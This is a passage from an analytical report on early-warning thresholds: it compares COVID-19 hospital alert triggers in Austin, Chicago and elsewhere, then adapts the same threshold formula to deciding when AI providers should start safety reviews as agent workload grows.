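They then gave the model four alert stages, each cutting transmission by a fixed amount. In a population with no immunity, each infected person would infect 2.29 others in the blue stage, 1.87 in yellow, 1.45 in orange and 1.02 in red, the stay-at-home stage. Yang and colleagues estimated these values from Austin's hospital data for February to October 2020. Without some immunity, cases would still grow slowly even in red, so the milder stages had to slow the epidemic well before red began.

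The next step was to decide which capacity to protect. Austin's hospitals estimated that they could take 1,500 COVID-19 patients, including 331 in intensive care. By August 2020, about 30% of the city's hospitalised COVID-19 patients were in ICUs. At that rate, 1,500 patients would have needed 450 ICU beds, so intensive care would have run out first. Yang and colleagues required ICU demand to stay within 331 beds in at least 95% of simulated epidemics.

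Many sets of thresholds could meet that requirement, including one that kept the city closed all year. To choose among them, the team gave each day a penalty based on its stage. A day in blue carries a penalty of one unit, and the penalty rises tenfold with each stricter stage, so a day in red carries 1,000 units, the same as 100 days in yellow. The factor of ten is a value judgement. A planner who thought a stay-at-home order was only slightly worse than closing indoor dining would probably issue one sooner.

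A computer then searched for the cheapest thresholds that met the 95% requirement over 300 simulated epidemics. The indicator was the average number of new COVID-19 hospital admissions per day, which gave earlier and clearer warning than the alternatives. The resulting rule was to enter yellow above 10 admissions a day, orange above 20 and red above 120. In a fresh set of 300 simulated epidemics, demand exceeded 331 beds in eight (2.7%).

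Yang and colleagues call this a 95% guarantee, but it assumes that people comply with each stage as they did in 2020 and that the 331 beds stay available. Austin lost more than a third of those beds before the winter wave arrived.

### Austin's rule against four others

Yang and colleagues ran four other rules through the same model. One was based on French alert levels and another on reopening criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute. The other two were variants of their own rule.

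| Rule | When the strictest stage begins | Chance of exceeding 331 ICU beds | Median days in the strictest stage | Median peak in ICU patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 | 255 |
| Austin, two stages only | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 | 268 |
| Austin, protecting all hospital beds instead of ICU beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 | 275 |
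| French-style | COVID-19 patients in 60% of ICU beds | 38% | 39 | 312 |
| Harvard | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 | 122 |

The French-style rule left the city short of beds in 38% of epidemics, more often than Austin's rule did, and waiting didn't spare the city restrictions, since the strictest stage lasted 39 days, against 14 under Austin's rule. The French study implies 11 days of unslowed growth, so by the basic rule a 60% threshold is safe only if patient numbers take at least 15 days to double. The French-style rule also stayed in its loosest stage until COVID-19 patients filled 30% of ICU beds, so the epidemic had more momentum by the time it reached 60%.

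Under the Harvard rule, hospitals never ran out of beds, but half of the simulated epidemics spent at least 42 days in the strictest stage. The median peak was 122 patients, so most of the intensive-care capacity stood empty. Whether that is wasteful depends on the goal. A rule that keeps infections low also prevents deaths, but Yang and colleagues scored the rules on beds and days of restriction.

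The Austin variants are more useful to a designer than the two outside rules, because fewer things differ between them. The rule that protected all hospital beds had the same yellow and orange thresholds as the main rule, but its red threshold was 200 admissions instead of 120. That one change raised the risk of overflow from 2.7% to 20% and cut the median time in red from 14 days to none. Without the blue and orange stages, the city remained safe but spent more than nine weeks in red, because it no longer had a moderate response to try first.

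The comparison favours Austin's rule in some ways. Yang and colleagues optimised it on the same model they used to score it, while the French and Harvard rules were developed elsewhere. The French rule was written for France, and the Harvard result depends on an assumption that tests caught one case in ten. But France's actual rule for its top alert level also required a high rate of infection in the region. The simulation left out that condition, which can only have made the rule trigger sooner.

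### Delay and strength

In the Chicago simulations, the strength of restrictions affected how high the threshold could be, but stronger restrictions could not make up for delay. Runge and colleagues ran 176 scenarios for the city's 516 beds, combining eleven ICU thresholds, four strengths of restriction, two levels of transmission and two delays.

With the smaller rise in transmission, a threshold of up to 60% was safe enough if the restrictions made the epidemic shrink. With the larger rise, the threshold could be no higher than 40%, even with restrictions strong enough that each infected person soon infected fewer than 0.75 others on average. A threshold of 80% failed at every strength of restriction and both levels of transmission, with average peak occupancy reaching or passing capacity.

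The 10–60% rise in risk from a seven-day delay is in percentage points, as the detailed results show. With an 80% threshold, the strongest restrictions and the smaller rise in transmission, the delay raised the risk by about 48 points, from 41.8% to 89.6%. With a 60% threshold and the larger rise in transmission, the risk rose from 37% to 97.4%. The basic rule explains why a week matters so much. At a ten-day doubling time, seven extra days of delay lower the safe threshold from 38% of capacity to 23%.

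The strength of restrictions still mattered up to a point. The weakest restrictions cut transmission by only 20%, so after the larger rise the epidemic kept growing and no threshold could keep the average peak within capacity. Once restrictions were strong enough to reverse the growth, making them stronger did little to lower the peak, but it did shorten the crisis. In runs that exceeded capacity after the larger rise, the shortage lasted 43 days on average when restrictions cut transmission by 40%, and 14 days when they cut it by 80%.

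Abernethy and Glass (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Optimal COVID-19 lockdown strategies in an age-structured SEIR model of Northern Ireland*. They simulated lockdowns triggered at anything from 0 to 2,000 hospital patients, with delays of up to 20 days. The lockdowns ranged from a 25% cut in transmission for 15 days to a 75% cut for 60 days. The timing of a lockdown did more than its strength to limit the peak number of patients in hospital and intensive care.

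For deaths, by contrast, the strength of the lockdown mattered more. The best threshold for limiting deaths was often higher than the best one for protecting hospitals, because very early lockdowns left most people without immunity and infections surged once restrictions ended. When Abernethy and Glass added a vaccination programme, the lowest thresholds became the best again, because lockdowns then delayed infections until people could be vaccinated. Their model overestimates deaths, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the numbers.

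*Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* (Keeling, Hill and colleagues, 2021) gives a starker example of how a threshold can protect hospital capacity without preventing most deaths. The paper simulated regional lockdowns that began whenever a region had more than 45 ICU patients per million people. The policy protected the health service, but the projected death toll by the start of 2023 was still 155,000, compared with 201,000 in an epidemic with no controls.

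The Chicago work also exposes a weakness in how Illinois counted beds. The state's 20% threshold for free ICU beds counted all patients, not only those with COVID-19. Runge and colleagues equate this threshold with COVID-19 patients filling about 40% to 50% of the beds available to them, and the upper figure assumes that other patients occupy 60% of all ICU beds. When other patients occupied 44% of ICU beds, the 2020 average, COVID-19 patients could fill 64% of the remaining beds before free beds fell to 20% of the total. That is above the study's recommended maximum of 60%. The same rule was therefore cautious in some weeks and too late in others, depending on how many beds other patients occupied.

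### Austin's thresholds in use

Austin introduced its alert system in May 2020 and changed the numbers repeatedly. The public chart had five stages, with Stage 5 as the strictest.

| Date of change | Stage 4 began at (admissions a day) | Stage 5 began at | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 (first version) | 20 | 70 | – |
| Mid-2020 | 40 | 70 to 123, depending on growth | Hospitals reported about 1,500 beds, and most patients stayed nine days or less |
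| November 2020 | 30 | 50 | Staff for only about 200 ICU beds |
| December 2021 | 25 | 50 | The Omicron variant |

None of these rows matches the published thresholds of 20 and 120, so the 2.7% risk of overflow applies to a similar rule, not the city's own. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin Public Health revises risk-based guidelines chart* sets out the mid-2020 version, which is the closest to the basic rule. Stage 5 began near 70 admissions a day if admissions were rising quickly, but could start as late as 123 if they were rising slowly.

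The thresholds changed in November because hospitals had cut their estimate of ICU beds for COVID-19 patients from 331 to 200. Other patients needed more of the beds, and staff were short. Mark Escott, the interim health authority, told WFAA that staffing becomes much scarcer when a surge hits the whole state. So the surge that raised demand for ICU care also reduced the capacity to provide it. Yang and colleagues recalculated the triggers quickly in October, but the city delayed the announcement until admissions began to rise, for fear that frequent changes would undermine public trust.

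Austin entered Stage 5 on 23 December 2020, when admissions averaged 54 a day. According to figures from KVUE, an average of 90 COVID-19 patients were then in intensive care, 45% of the new capacity. In Community Impact's *Travis County moves to Stage 5 under COVID-19 risk guidelines* (2020), Escott defended acting at that point, saying that "if you wait to pull the alarm until the hospitals are already full", the surge continues until it overwhelms them. The number of ICU patients still more than doubled, peaking just below 200 on 12 January, 20 days after the city acted. If the city had waited for 120 patients and the number had then grown by the same factor, more than 60 people would have had no ICU bed.

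On the day of the announcement, the UT COVID-19 Modeling Consortium (2020) estimated a 36% chance of reaching 200 ICU patients by 7 January if transmission during Christmas week matched that of the days after Thanksgiving. This implied a 64% chance of staying below 200, well short of a 95% guarantee.

By spring, vaccination was changing the risk of relaxing restrictions from week to week. Arslan, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 alert stages, healthcare projections and mortality patterns in Austin, Texas*, estimated that relaxing to Stage 2 on 7 April would have carried a 48% chance of exceeding ICU capacity, compared with 3% three weeks later.

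The system then failed during the Delta wave in the summer of 2021. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin-Travis County returns to Stage 5 COVID-19 guidelines* reported that COVID-19 patients in Austin's ICUs rose from 24 on 4 July to 161 on 4 August, doubling about every 11 days. Under the basic rule with a 14-day lead time, the city would have acted at about 85 patients. It declared Stage 5 on 5 August, with four-fifths of its capacity already in use. On 17 September it had 223 COVID-19 patients in intensive care and staff for 200, according to Community Impact's *Austin ICUs remain crowded with COVID-19 patients delaying some critical care* (2021). Earlier that week, more than 20 people in surrounding counties had been waiting for transfer to Austin, most of them with problems such as strokes and heart attacks.

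Daily admissions reached the threshold of 50 at the end of July and had climbed to 67 by the day before the announcement, according to Community Impact's *Austin-Travis County officially moves to Stage 5 coronavirus risk* (2021). The threshold had also become too high, because Delta patients stayed longer in intensive care and each admission used more capacity. There were 161 ICU patients in August when admissions were at 67 a day, compared with 90 in December when admissions were at 54. An earlier announcement might not have achieved much, though, because the governor had barred local mandates and Stage 5 by then consisted only of recommendations.

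The thresholds for relaxing restrictions also had problems. In November, Arslan, Morton and colleagues (2021) reported in *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* that 21% of their simulated epidemics fell low enough for the city to return to Stage 1 before the end of the year. All of these then rebounded fast enough to threaten ICU capacity. The thresholds had come from a model of an earlier virus in a largely unvaccinated city.

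### What Austin's record can prove

Yang and colleagues make a good case that the system worked up to the spring of 2021. ICU demand stayed just within capacity during the winter. By 22 March 2021, Travis County, which contains most of Austin, had recorded 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 residents, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The counties containing Houston, Dallas and San Antonio had recorded 120, 143 and 162. Austin's hospital region also spent the fewest days of the 22 in Texas under the state's winter restrictions, which applied where hospitals were fullest.

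These figures are consistent with the trigger having worked, but also with several other explanations, because cities differ in other ways that affect deaths. Within Austin, Arslan, Sürer and colleagues found far higher death rates in postcodes with more poverty and crowded housing, and some areas had more than three times the rate of others. A city with fewer such neighbourhoods would have had fewer deaths under any alert system.

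The timing of events doesn't settle the matter either, because several measures overlapped. Austin ordered masks and limited gatherings on 15 June 2020, Texas closed bars on 26 June, and the state added its own mask order on 3 July, according to *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data*. The epidemic slowed soon afterwards, but nobody can say how much the city's measures contributed. People also react to the news without waiting for an order, so a trigger that fires near the top of a wave will look effective even if it does nothing. In Chicago, Runge and colleagues estimate that transmission had begun to fall before the stay-at-home advisory of 20 November 2020, when COVID-19 patients occupied 53% of the ICU beds available to them.

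Escott and the city's mayor, Stephen Adler, helped to build the system and also co-wrote the Austin study that judged it. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and they are open about how narrowly the city escaped in January. But a slightly worse Christmas would have put the peak above 200, and the same trigger would then have been judged a failure.

A few studies of similar systems include comparison groups, which makes them more convincing. *Impact of tiered restrictions in December 2020 on COVID-19 hospitalisations in England* uses a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other areas used to estimate what would have happened without the restrictions. It also notes that much of the evidence on hospitalisations comes from simulations. In *Is a tiered restrictions system an effective intervention for COVID-19 control?*, Moniz, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared how fast cases grew in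 areas of Portugal under different tiers.

Even these designs can show that a stricter tier slowed the virus, but not that the threshold for entering it was right. Testing the threshold would require comparing similar cities that used the same restrictions with different thresholds, and during the pandemic cities usually changed both at once. The evidence for any particular threshold, whether 38%, 60% or 120 admissions a day, therefore still comes almost entirely from models.

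## Setting the number for AI capacity

An AI provider can use the hospital planners' formula with its reviewed load limit in place of the number of beds. It can use its own logs to measure how fast load is growing, whereas Austin had to infer the spread of the virus from hospital admissions. But its load limit depends on the reviewers' judgement, unlike a count of hospital beds.

### An illustrative calculation

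Suppose a provider's last safety review covers up to 10 million agent-hours a day, the work of about 417,000 agents running around the clock. The provider now serves 5 million agent-hours a day, and its load quadruples each year. It takes three months to order a review, complete it and put its conclusions into effect. These figures are hypothetical, so the result illustrates the method and doesn't recommend a level.

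Over three months, load grows by a factor of 4^(3/12), or about 1.41. The threshold therefore has to be

10 million ÷ 1.41 ≈ 7.1 million agent-hours a day

Load reaches that level in three months, which leaves another three for the review before it reaches 10 million.

If load grew twice as fast, it would increase sixteenfold in one year instead of two. A threshold of 7.1 million agent-hours a day would then leave only six weeks before load reached the limit. By the end of a three-month review, the provider would be serving 14.1 million, 41% more than the limit. To finish in time, it would have to start the review at 5 million, which is today's load.

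For the same limit of 10 million, the formula gives these thresholds, in millions of agent-hours a day:

| Growth in load | One-month review | Three-month review | Six-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold a year | 9.4 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Fourfold a year | 8.9 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| Sixteenfold a year | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Twofold a month | 5.0 | 1.25 | 0.16 |

A faster review can make up for faster growth. If the provider could finish the review in six weeks, a trigger of 7.1 million would be early enough even at sixteenfold growth, though a review done in half the time may also find less.

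A provider can also cap its load at the limit by turning away new work. If a review is late, the provider then loses customers, but its load stays within what the reviewers approved. The threshold mostly protects revenue in this case, which gives managers a reason to respect it. Without a cap, the threshold is the only protection, and it fails if the growth forecast is too low.

### How fast load might grow

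Fourfold growth matches a recent estimate of Anthropic's compute spending. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

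Spending is a poor measure of load, though. Much of the money pays for research and training, some hardware stands idle, and newer chips do more work for the same price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows how far measures of growth can diverge within one company. The electrical power of OpenAI's computing fleet roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while its computing capacity quadrupled each year. About half of the 2025 compute went to inference. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, so inference must have grown faster than the total. If inference had a third of the compute in 2024, for example, it would have grown about sixfold in a year.

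Other proxies give different growth rates. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing 7.5-fold a year in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's forecast for its data centres implies growth in electrical power of only about 2.5-fold a year to the end of 2027. A rough estimate of growth is still good enough for a three-month review, because the formula gives a threshold of 8.0 million at 2.5-fold growth and 6.0 million at 7.5-fold growth.

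Parts of the load can grow much faster than the total. OpenAI already counts its internal agent work in a unit close to the agent-hour. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in under three months. Epoch AI estimates that the researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month.

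If a company's load doubles every month, a three-month review would have to begin at an eighth of the limit to finish before the load reaches the limit. No company can keep this up for long, since a year of it would multiply the load by 4,096, but three months is long enough to overrun a limit. Growth in a research team's load may barely show in the company-wide total, so agents that work on the company's own models probably need a separate limit.

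### A fixed number

A rule could state the threshold as a fixed number, as a multiple of the load at the last review, or as a ratio of load to oversight capacity. For the imaginary provider, all three can give 7.1 million today, but they give different numbers as the provider grows.

A fixed number is the easiest to write down and check. The laws on training compute use fixed numbers, so they illustrate what happens to such thresholds as technology advances. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the California and New York laws. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this training compute among large and small models, following the pattern from 2017 to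 2023.

| | About April 2025 (count) | End of 2026 (median forecast and 90% interval) | End of 2028 (median forecast and 90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 30 | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

A later tally by Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, near the bottom of the range of 32 to 64 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2025. The tally can't settle whether the forecast is too high, because developers increasingly withhold the dataset sizes and parameter counts that outsiders need to estimate training compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But the report also found that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, which is some reason to expect a lower total. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start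 of 2027, which is within Kumar and Manning's range for that threshold.

Even at the low end of the forecast, the EU threshold would cover more than three times as many models in 2028 as in April 2025. A fixed load threshold would likewise cover more providers as their loads grew. If a law required every provider to undergo a review at 7.1 million agent-hours a day, a provider that serves 1 million today would reach that level in 17 months with load growing fourfold a year. If the threshold were set in chips or operations per second, the amount of agent work it represented would also change. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same amount of compute supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

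Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. Their median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. However, a model that drops out of scope because a rival has trained a bigger one is as dangerous as before. As Kumar and Manning recognise, the choice between a fixed and a moving threshold depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. For oversight of a growing load, the absolute amount seems more relevant, so a moving load threshold should be set relative to the provider's own load at its last review, not the industry leader's load.

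### A multiple of the last reviewed level

Suppose the imaginary provider must start a review whenever load reaches 1.41 times its level at the end of the last review. One review starts at 7.1 million and finishes at 10 million, and the next starts at 14.1 million. If load grows fourfold a year, a three-month review starts every six months. Each review must approve a limit of at least twice the load at the time it ends, because load will double before the next review finishes. A limit of only 1.41 times that load would require the next review to begin immediately. The reviewers are therefore always judging a system larger than any they have seen. Five such reviews in a row would let the load grow 32-fold in two and a half years.

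Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of its framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 14 May 2025. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed that way. A model could qualify with a fourfold increase in *effective compute*, meaning that it performed as well as the older model would have with four times as much training compute, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms.

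A model also qualified for assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements since the last one. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. Its Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment even if a model did not qualify. Ideally, the testing and the resulting decision would take about a month.

The clock and the multiple complement each other because whichever is reached first starts the assessment. Anthropic's later policy gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month clock would run out first. If progress were twice as fast, the fourfold increase would take less than four months and would start the assessment before the clock ran out. A load trigger could combine a clock and a multiple in the same way,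 and agent-hours are far easier to count than effective compute, which Anthropic called an open research question.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, introduced in February 2026, relies more on scheduled reports and judgement. Under version 3.4, dated 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already publicly analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically. The third version also dropped the earlier promise to stop scaling, regardless of what competitors did, if safeguards fell short.

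One condition in version 3.4 does concern use, requiring Risk Reports to cover any internal model that the company is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", but the policy doesn't define "large-scale". A load figure would make that condition checkable. It would also help between reports, which may be up to six months apart. At sixteenfold annual growth, the imaginary provider's load could rise from 5 million to 20 million agent-hours in that time.

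### A test for the pace of progress

Version 3.4 also has a numerical test based on speed instead of size. Anthropic treats AI research as automated enough to need stronger safeguards if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The second condition is met when the company observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. It isn't met if headcount or extra chips explain the change.

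Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, twice that rate is roughly 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The imaginary provider's move from fourfold to sixteenfold growth also doubles the rate. Anthropic's baseline is either the rate it would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for all developers, who would measure progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

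This kind of test is less likely to go out of date than a fixed number, but it is hard to apply. Researchers disagree about how to measure progress in general, and a baseline built from three generations of models takes a long time to assemble. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which allows earlier action but relies more on the company's own forecast. The policy adds that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards may be sensible. One reasonable measure for such a threshold would be agent-hours spent on the company's own research. Fourfold annual growth adds 12% a month and sixteenfold growth adds 26%, so a company could see the difference in its logs fairly quickly.

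### A ratio to oversight capacity

So far, the imaginary provider's limit has been fixed at 10 million agent-hours a day until the next review. If the limit instead depended on how much its staff can check, the provider could raise it by hiring. If people read one agent-hour in a thousand and spend half an hour on each, 10 million agent-hours a day require 625 readers working eight-hour shifts.

Suppose the provider employs that many readers and doubles the number every year. After a year they can cover 20 million agent-hours a day, and load takes twelve months to catch up with them instead of six. Load then doubles each year relative to oversight capacity, so the formula puts the threshold at 84% of what the readers can cover. The provider reaches that threshold after nine months, when it serves 14.1 million agent-hours a day and has readers for 16.8 million. At sixteenfold growth, the same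 hiring only extends the time load takes to catch up from three months to four, and the review has to start within a month.

Unlike the other rules, a ratio also responds to a loss of staff. At a load of 5 million, the provider would cross the 84% threshold if the number of readers fell from 625 to about 370. But a provider that expanded load and staff in proportion would never cross it. Letting load grow this way would be a mistake if the reviewers chose 10 million because their tests didn't support anything larger, since hiring readers doesn't extend those tests.

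The best rule for this provider would probably start a review when load reached 1.41 times the last reviewed level or 84% of oversight capacity, whichever came first, and after six months in any case. A fixed number would still be useful for exempting providers too small to be worth reviewing. It would need occasional updates, though an outdated exemption does less damage than an outdated limit.

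### Where experts agree

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society in autumn 2024 about their agreement with 98 statements. Most of the statements concerned training compute, capabilities or risk, but several results are relevant to a load trigger. On a scale from −2 to 2, the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average agreement (1.56). The experts firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43), and they preferred a panel of stakeholders (1.08) to governments acting alone (−0.42). They also supported checking at regular intervals (1.41), either after a number of months or a given rise in training compute.

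Survey respondents disagreed most about whether any threshold should use training compute. The average response was close to neutral (0.28), but people in the private sector leaned slightly against using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.79). Served load might well divide them in the same way, because it is also easy to count and only loosely related to harm. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 14 of 45 participants suggested thresholds based on how people use a system and how widely, which is closer to load than anything in the main results.

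Support for numerical thresholds as such was moderate (0.62), and almost a third of those who answered neither agreed nor disagreed. The survey predates the rapid growth of agents in 2026. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how to set thresholds may have suggested to them that thresholds are desirable.

### A needless review or a missed one

The experts wanted a company to look harder at any system that exceeds a risk threshold before deploying it (1.49), but they were neutral on an automatic ban (0.00), mainly because they considered methods for estimating risk unreliable. If a trigger only starts a review, a false alarm wastes only the time and effort spent on that review.

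A review is worthwhile if p × H is greater than c, where c is the cost of the review, p is the chance that it finds a serious fault, and H is the harm that fixing the fault would prevent. Suppose a review costs $10 million, including delayed sales. If the fault would cause $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophic risk in American state laws, the chance of finding it has to be more than 1%. If the damage would be $100 million, the chance has to be more than 10%.

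An unnecessary review takes staff time as well as money. If 50 of the 625 readers spent three months helping the reviewers, the provider would lose 8% of its oversight capacity just as load was approaching the limit. Staff who have been through several unnecessary reviews may also take the next one less seriously. A provider could reduce these problems by first spending a few days checking whether the conditions of the last review still hold, and doing a full review only if they don't. Missing a necessary review is usually worse, though, because a provider can shorten an unnecessary review but can't always undo the harm from a fault that nobody found.

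Uncertainty about growth is another reason to start early. If the provider can't tell whether load will grow fourfold or sixteenfold, and the review might take four months, the safe threshold is 4.0 million, which its load has already passed. If the provider starts now and growth stays at fourfold, the review will have started only three months earlier than necessary.

The hardest quantity to estimate is H. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the yearly number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. Load affects the number of attempts, which doubles if use doubles and the share of malicious users stays the same. But Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. They anchor the worldwide cost of cybercrime without AI at $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from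 $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a number.

Austin's planners could count their 331 intensive-care beds, so they didn't need an estimate like this to know their capacity. A 332nd patient would have no bed, and the veterans' hospital study gives some idea of how much crowding raises the risk of death. Nothing comparable happens when an AI provider goes one agent-hour over 10 million, and no study shows how much more harm to expect at 12 million agent-hours than at 8 million.

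The formula can make the threshold look more precise than it is. If reviewers could defend any limit from 5 million to 20 million agent-hours, the threshold could be anywhere from 3.5 million to 14 million, a far wider range than the uncertainty about growth produces. A provider can simulate its own growth and choose a threshold that gives the review time to finish in 95% of cases, as Austin did for its hospital beds, but the threshold will still be wrong if the limit is wrong. Reviewers can improve the limit over time by recording how many faults they expect at 10 million agent-hours and comparing that forecast with what the provider's staff later find.

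## Choosing early indicators

A threshold leaves time to act only if the figure it is set on moves early enough. Austin could have tracked cases, patients in intensive care or deaths instead of admissions, and each would have given the city a different amount of warning.

A good early indicator changes well before the harm occurs and rarely changes when no harm follows. It is also quick to report, and a given value means much the same thing over time. No hospital indicator met all four conditions, and the ones that gave the longest warning were often the hardest to interpret.

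### Lead times in the hospital data

*Early indicators of intensive care unit bed requirement during the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) compared six daily figures from the Paris region during the first wave of 2020, shifting each one a day at a time until it best matched the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care. Emergency calls about suspected COVID-19 led the intensive care numbers by 23 days, the share of tests coming back positive by 15, ambulance dispatches by 14, emergency department visits by 13 and doctors' emergency home visits by 12.

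These lead times are long partly because ICU occupancy peaks later than new ICU admissions do. Emergency calls led new admissions by 13 days, and test positivity led them by only four. Tests were scarce at the time and went mainly to hospital patients and health staff, so positivity might give more warning where anyone can get a test.

Family doctors' records don't depend on testing policy. In Catalonia in 2020, doctors' diagnoses of acute respiratory infection led ICU occupancy by 17.3 days, according to *Acute respiratory infection rates in primary care anticipate ICU bed occupancy*.

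Wastewater monitoring doesn't depend on anyone visiting a doctor, because infected people shed the virus whether or not they feel ill. In *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) analysed 345 sewage samples from Montpellier over five and a half years. During the pandemic, viral levels moved 8 to 12 days ahead of hospital admissions and up to 30 days ahead of deaths. But about a quarter of the time shifts that best aligned the viral and health curves could have been due to chance, and in 13.5% of the others the health figure moved first. The researchers also calculated these leads afterwards from the complete curves, whereas an official in the middle of a wave has only the first part.

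Lead times can also change. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* reports that in Ottawa and Hamilton, wastewater led hospital admissions by 10 to 14 days before mass vaccination but by only three or four days afterwards. The correlation became stronger over that period, so a health department that checked only the correlation would not have noticed that it had lost about a week of warning. The meaning of a given viral level changed too. Liabeuf and colleagues cite a model in which people infected with the Omicron variant shed 50–60% less virus, so the same level in the sewer could represent twice as many infections.

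Wastewater data is probably most useful alongside other data. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* reports that, in New York State, adding it to a model for predicting hospital admissions made the model 15% more accurate than one using case counts alone.

| Indicator | Lead time | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater | 8–12 days before admissions in Montpellier; 10–14 and later 3–4 days in two Canadian cities | When variants or vaccination change how much virus people shed |
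| Case counts | Roughly 3–5 days before admissions | When more or fewer people get tested |
| Test positivity | 15 days before ICU occupancy in Paris, but 4 before new ICU patients | When a different group of people gets tested |
| Hospital admissions | About a day before a patient's move to intensive care | When a variant changes how many patients need intensive care, or for how long |
| ICU occupancy | None, because it measures the shortage itself | When patients stay for a longer or shorter time |
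| Deaths | Roughly 6–9 days after admissions | When treatment improves or reports arrive late |

The figures for case counts and deaths are rough because they come from subtracting one wastewater lead time from another in the Greek and Canadian data that *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* summarises.

### Why Austin watched admissions

Yang and colleagues rejected case counts because these rose and fell with Austin's capacity to test, perhaps more than with the epidemic. Deaths reflected the epidemic better, but fatal illness lasted three weeks on average and reporting took additional time. The number of patients in hospital was timelier, but it depended on how long they stayed and whether there was somewhere to discharge them to. They therefore chose daily admissions, which few public dashboards included, so the city had to collect the figures from its hospitals.

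The Paris study probably supports Austin's decision not to use occupancy, even though its figure for hospital admissions gave no warning of ICU occupancy. That figure peaked five days after ICU occupancy and 18 days after new ICU admissions. New arrivals are unlikely to peak so late, so the figure was probably a count of patients already in hospital.

Hospital admissions are also an imperfect indicator, because the share of patients who go on to need intensive care can change. Tran Kiem and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 19% in their French model. With a ten-day doubling time, the right threshold for a lockdown ranged from 19 to 30 hospital admissions per million people a day, depending on the share, but only from 3.2 to 3.3 ICU admissions. A planner who is unsure how severe the disease is can therefore set a more dependable threshold on ICU admissions, though it gives slightly less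 warning.

Chicago tried to get earlier warning by sampling people with mild illness. Its testing sites recorded when symptoms began, and the city counted only people who had fallen ill within the previous four days. Toh, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Design of effective outpatient sentinel surveillance for COVID-19 decision-making*, simulated this system with an alarm that went off when each infected person infected more than 1.05 others on average for five days in a row. If the sites caught at least a fifth of mild cases, the alarm came two to six days earlier than one based on hospital admissions, and there were fewer false alarms.

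The occupancy alarm was the slowest, even though the simulation assumed that occupancy figures took one day to arrive and admissions figures took five. Fast reporting alone was therefore not enough to make an indicator early. Some of the outpatient system's advantage over admissions came from the five-day delay, so a city whose hospitals report admissions daily would gain less from the outpatient system.

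### Germany's incomplete figures

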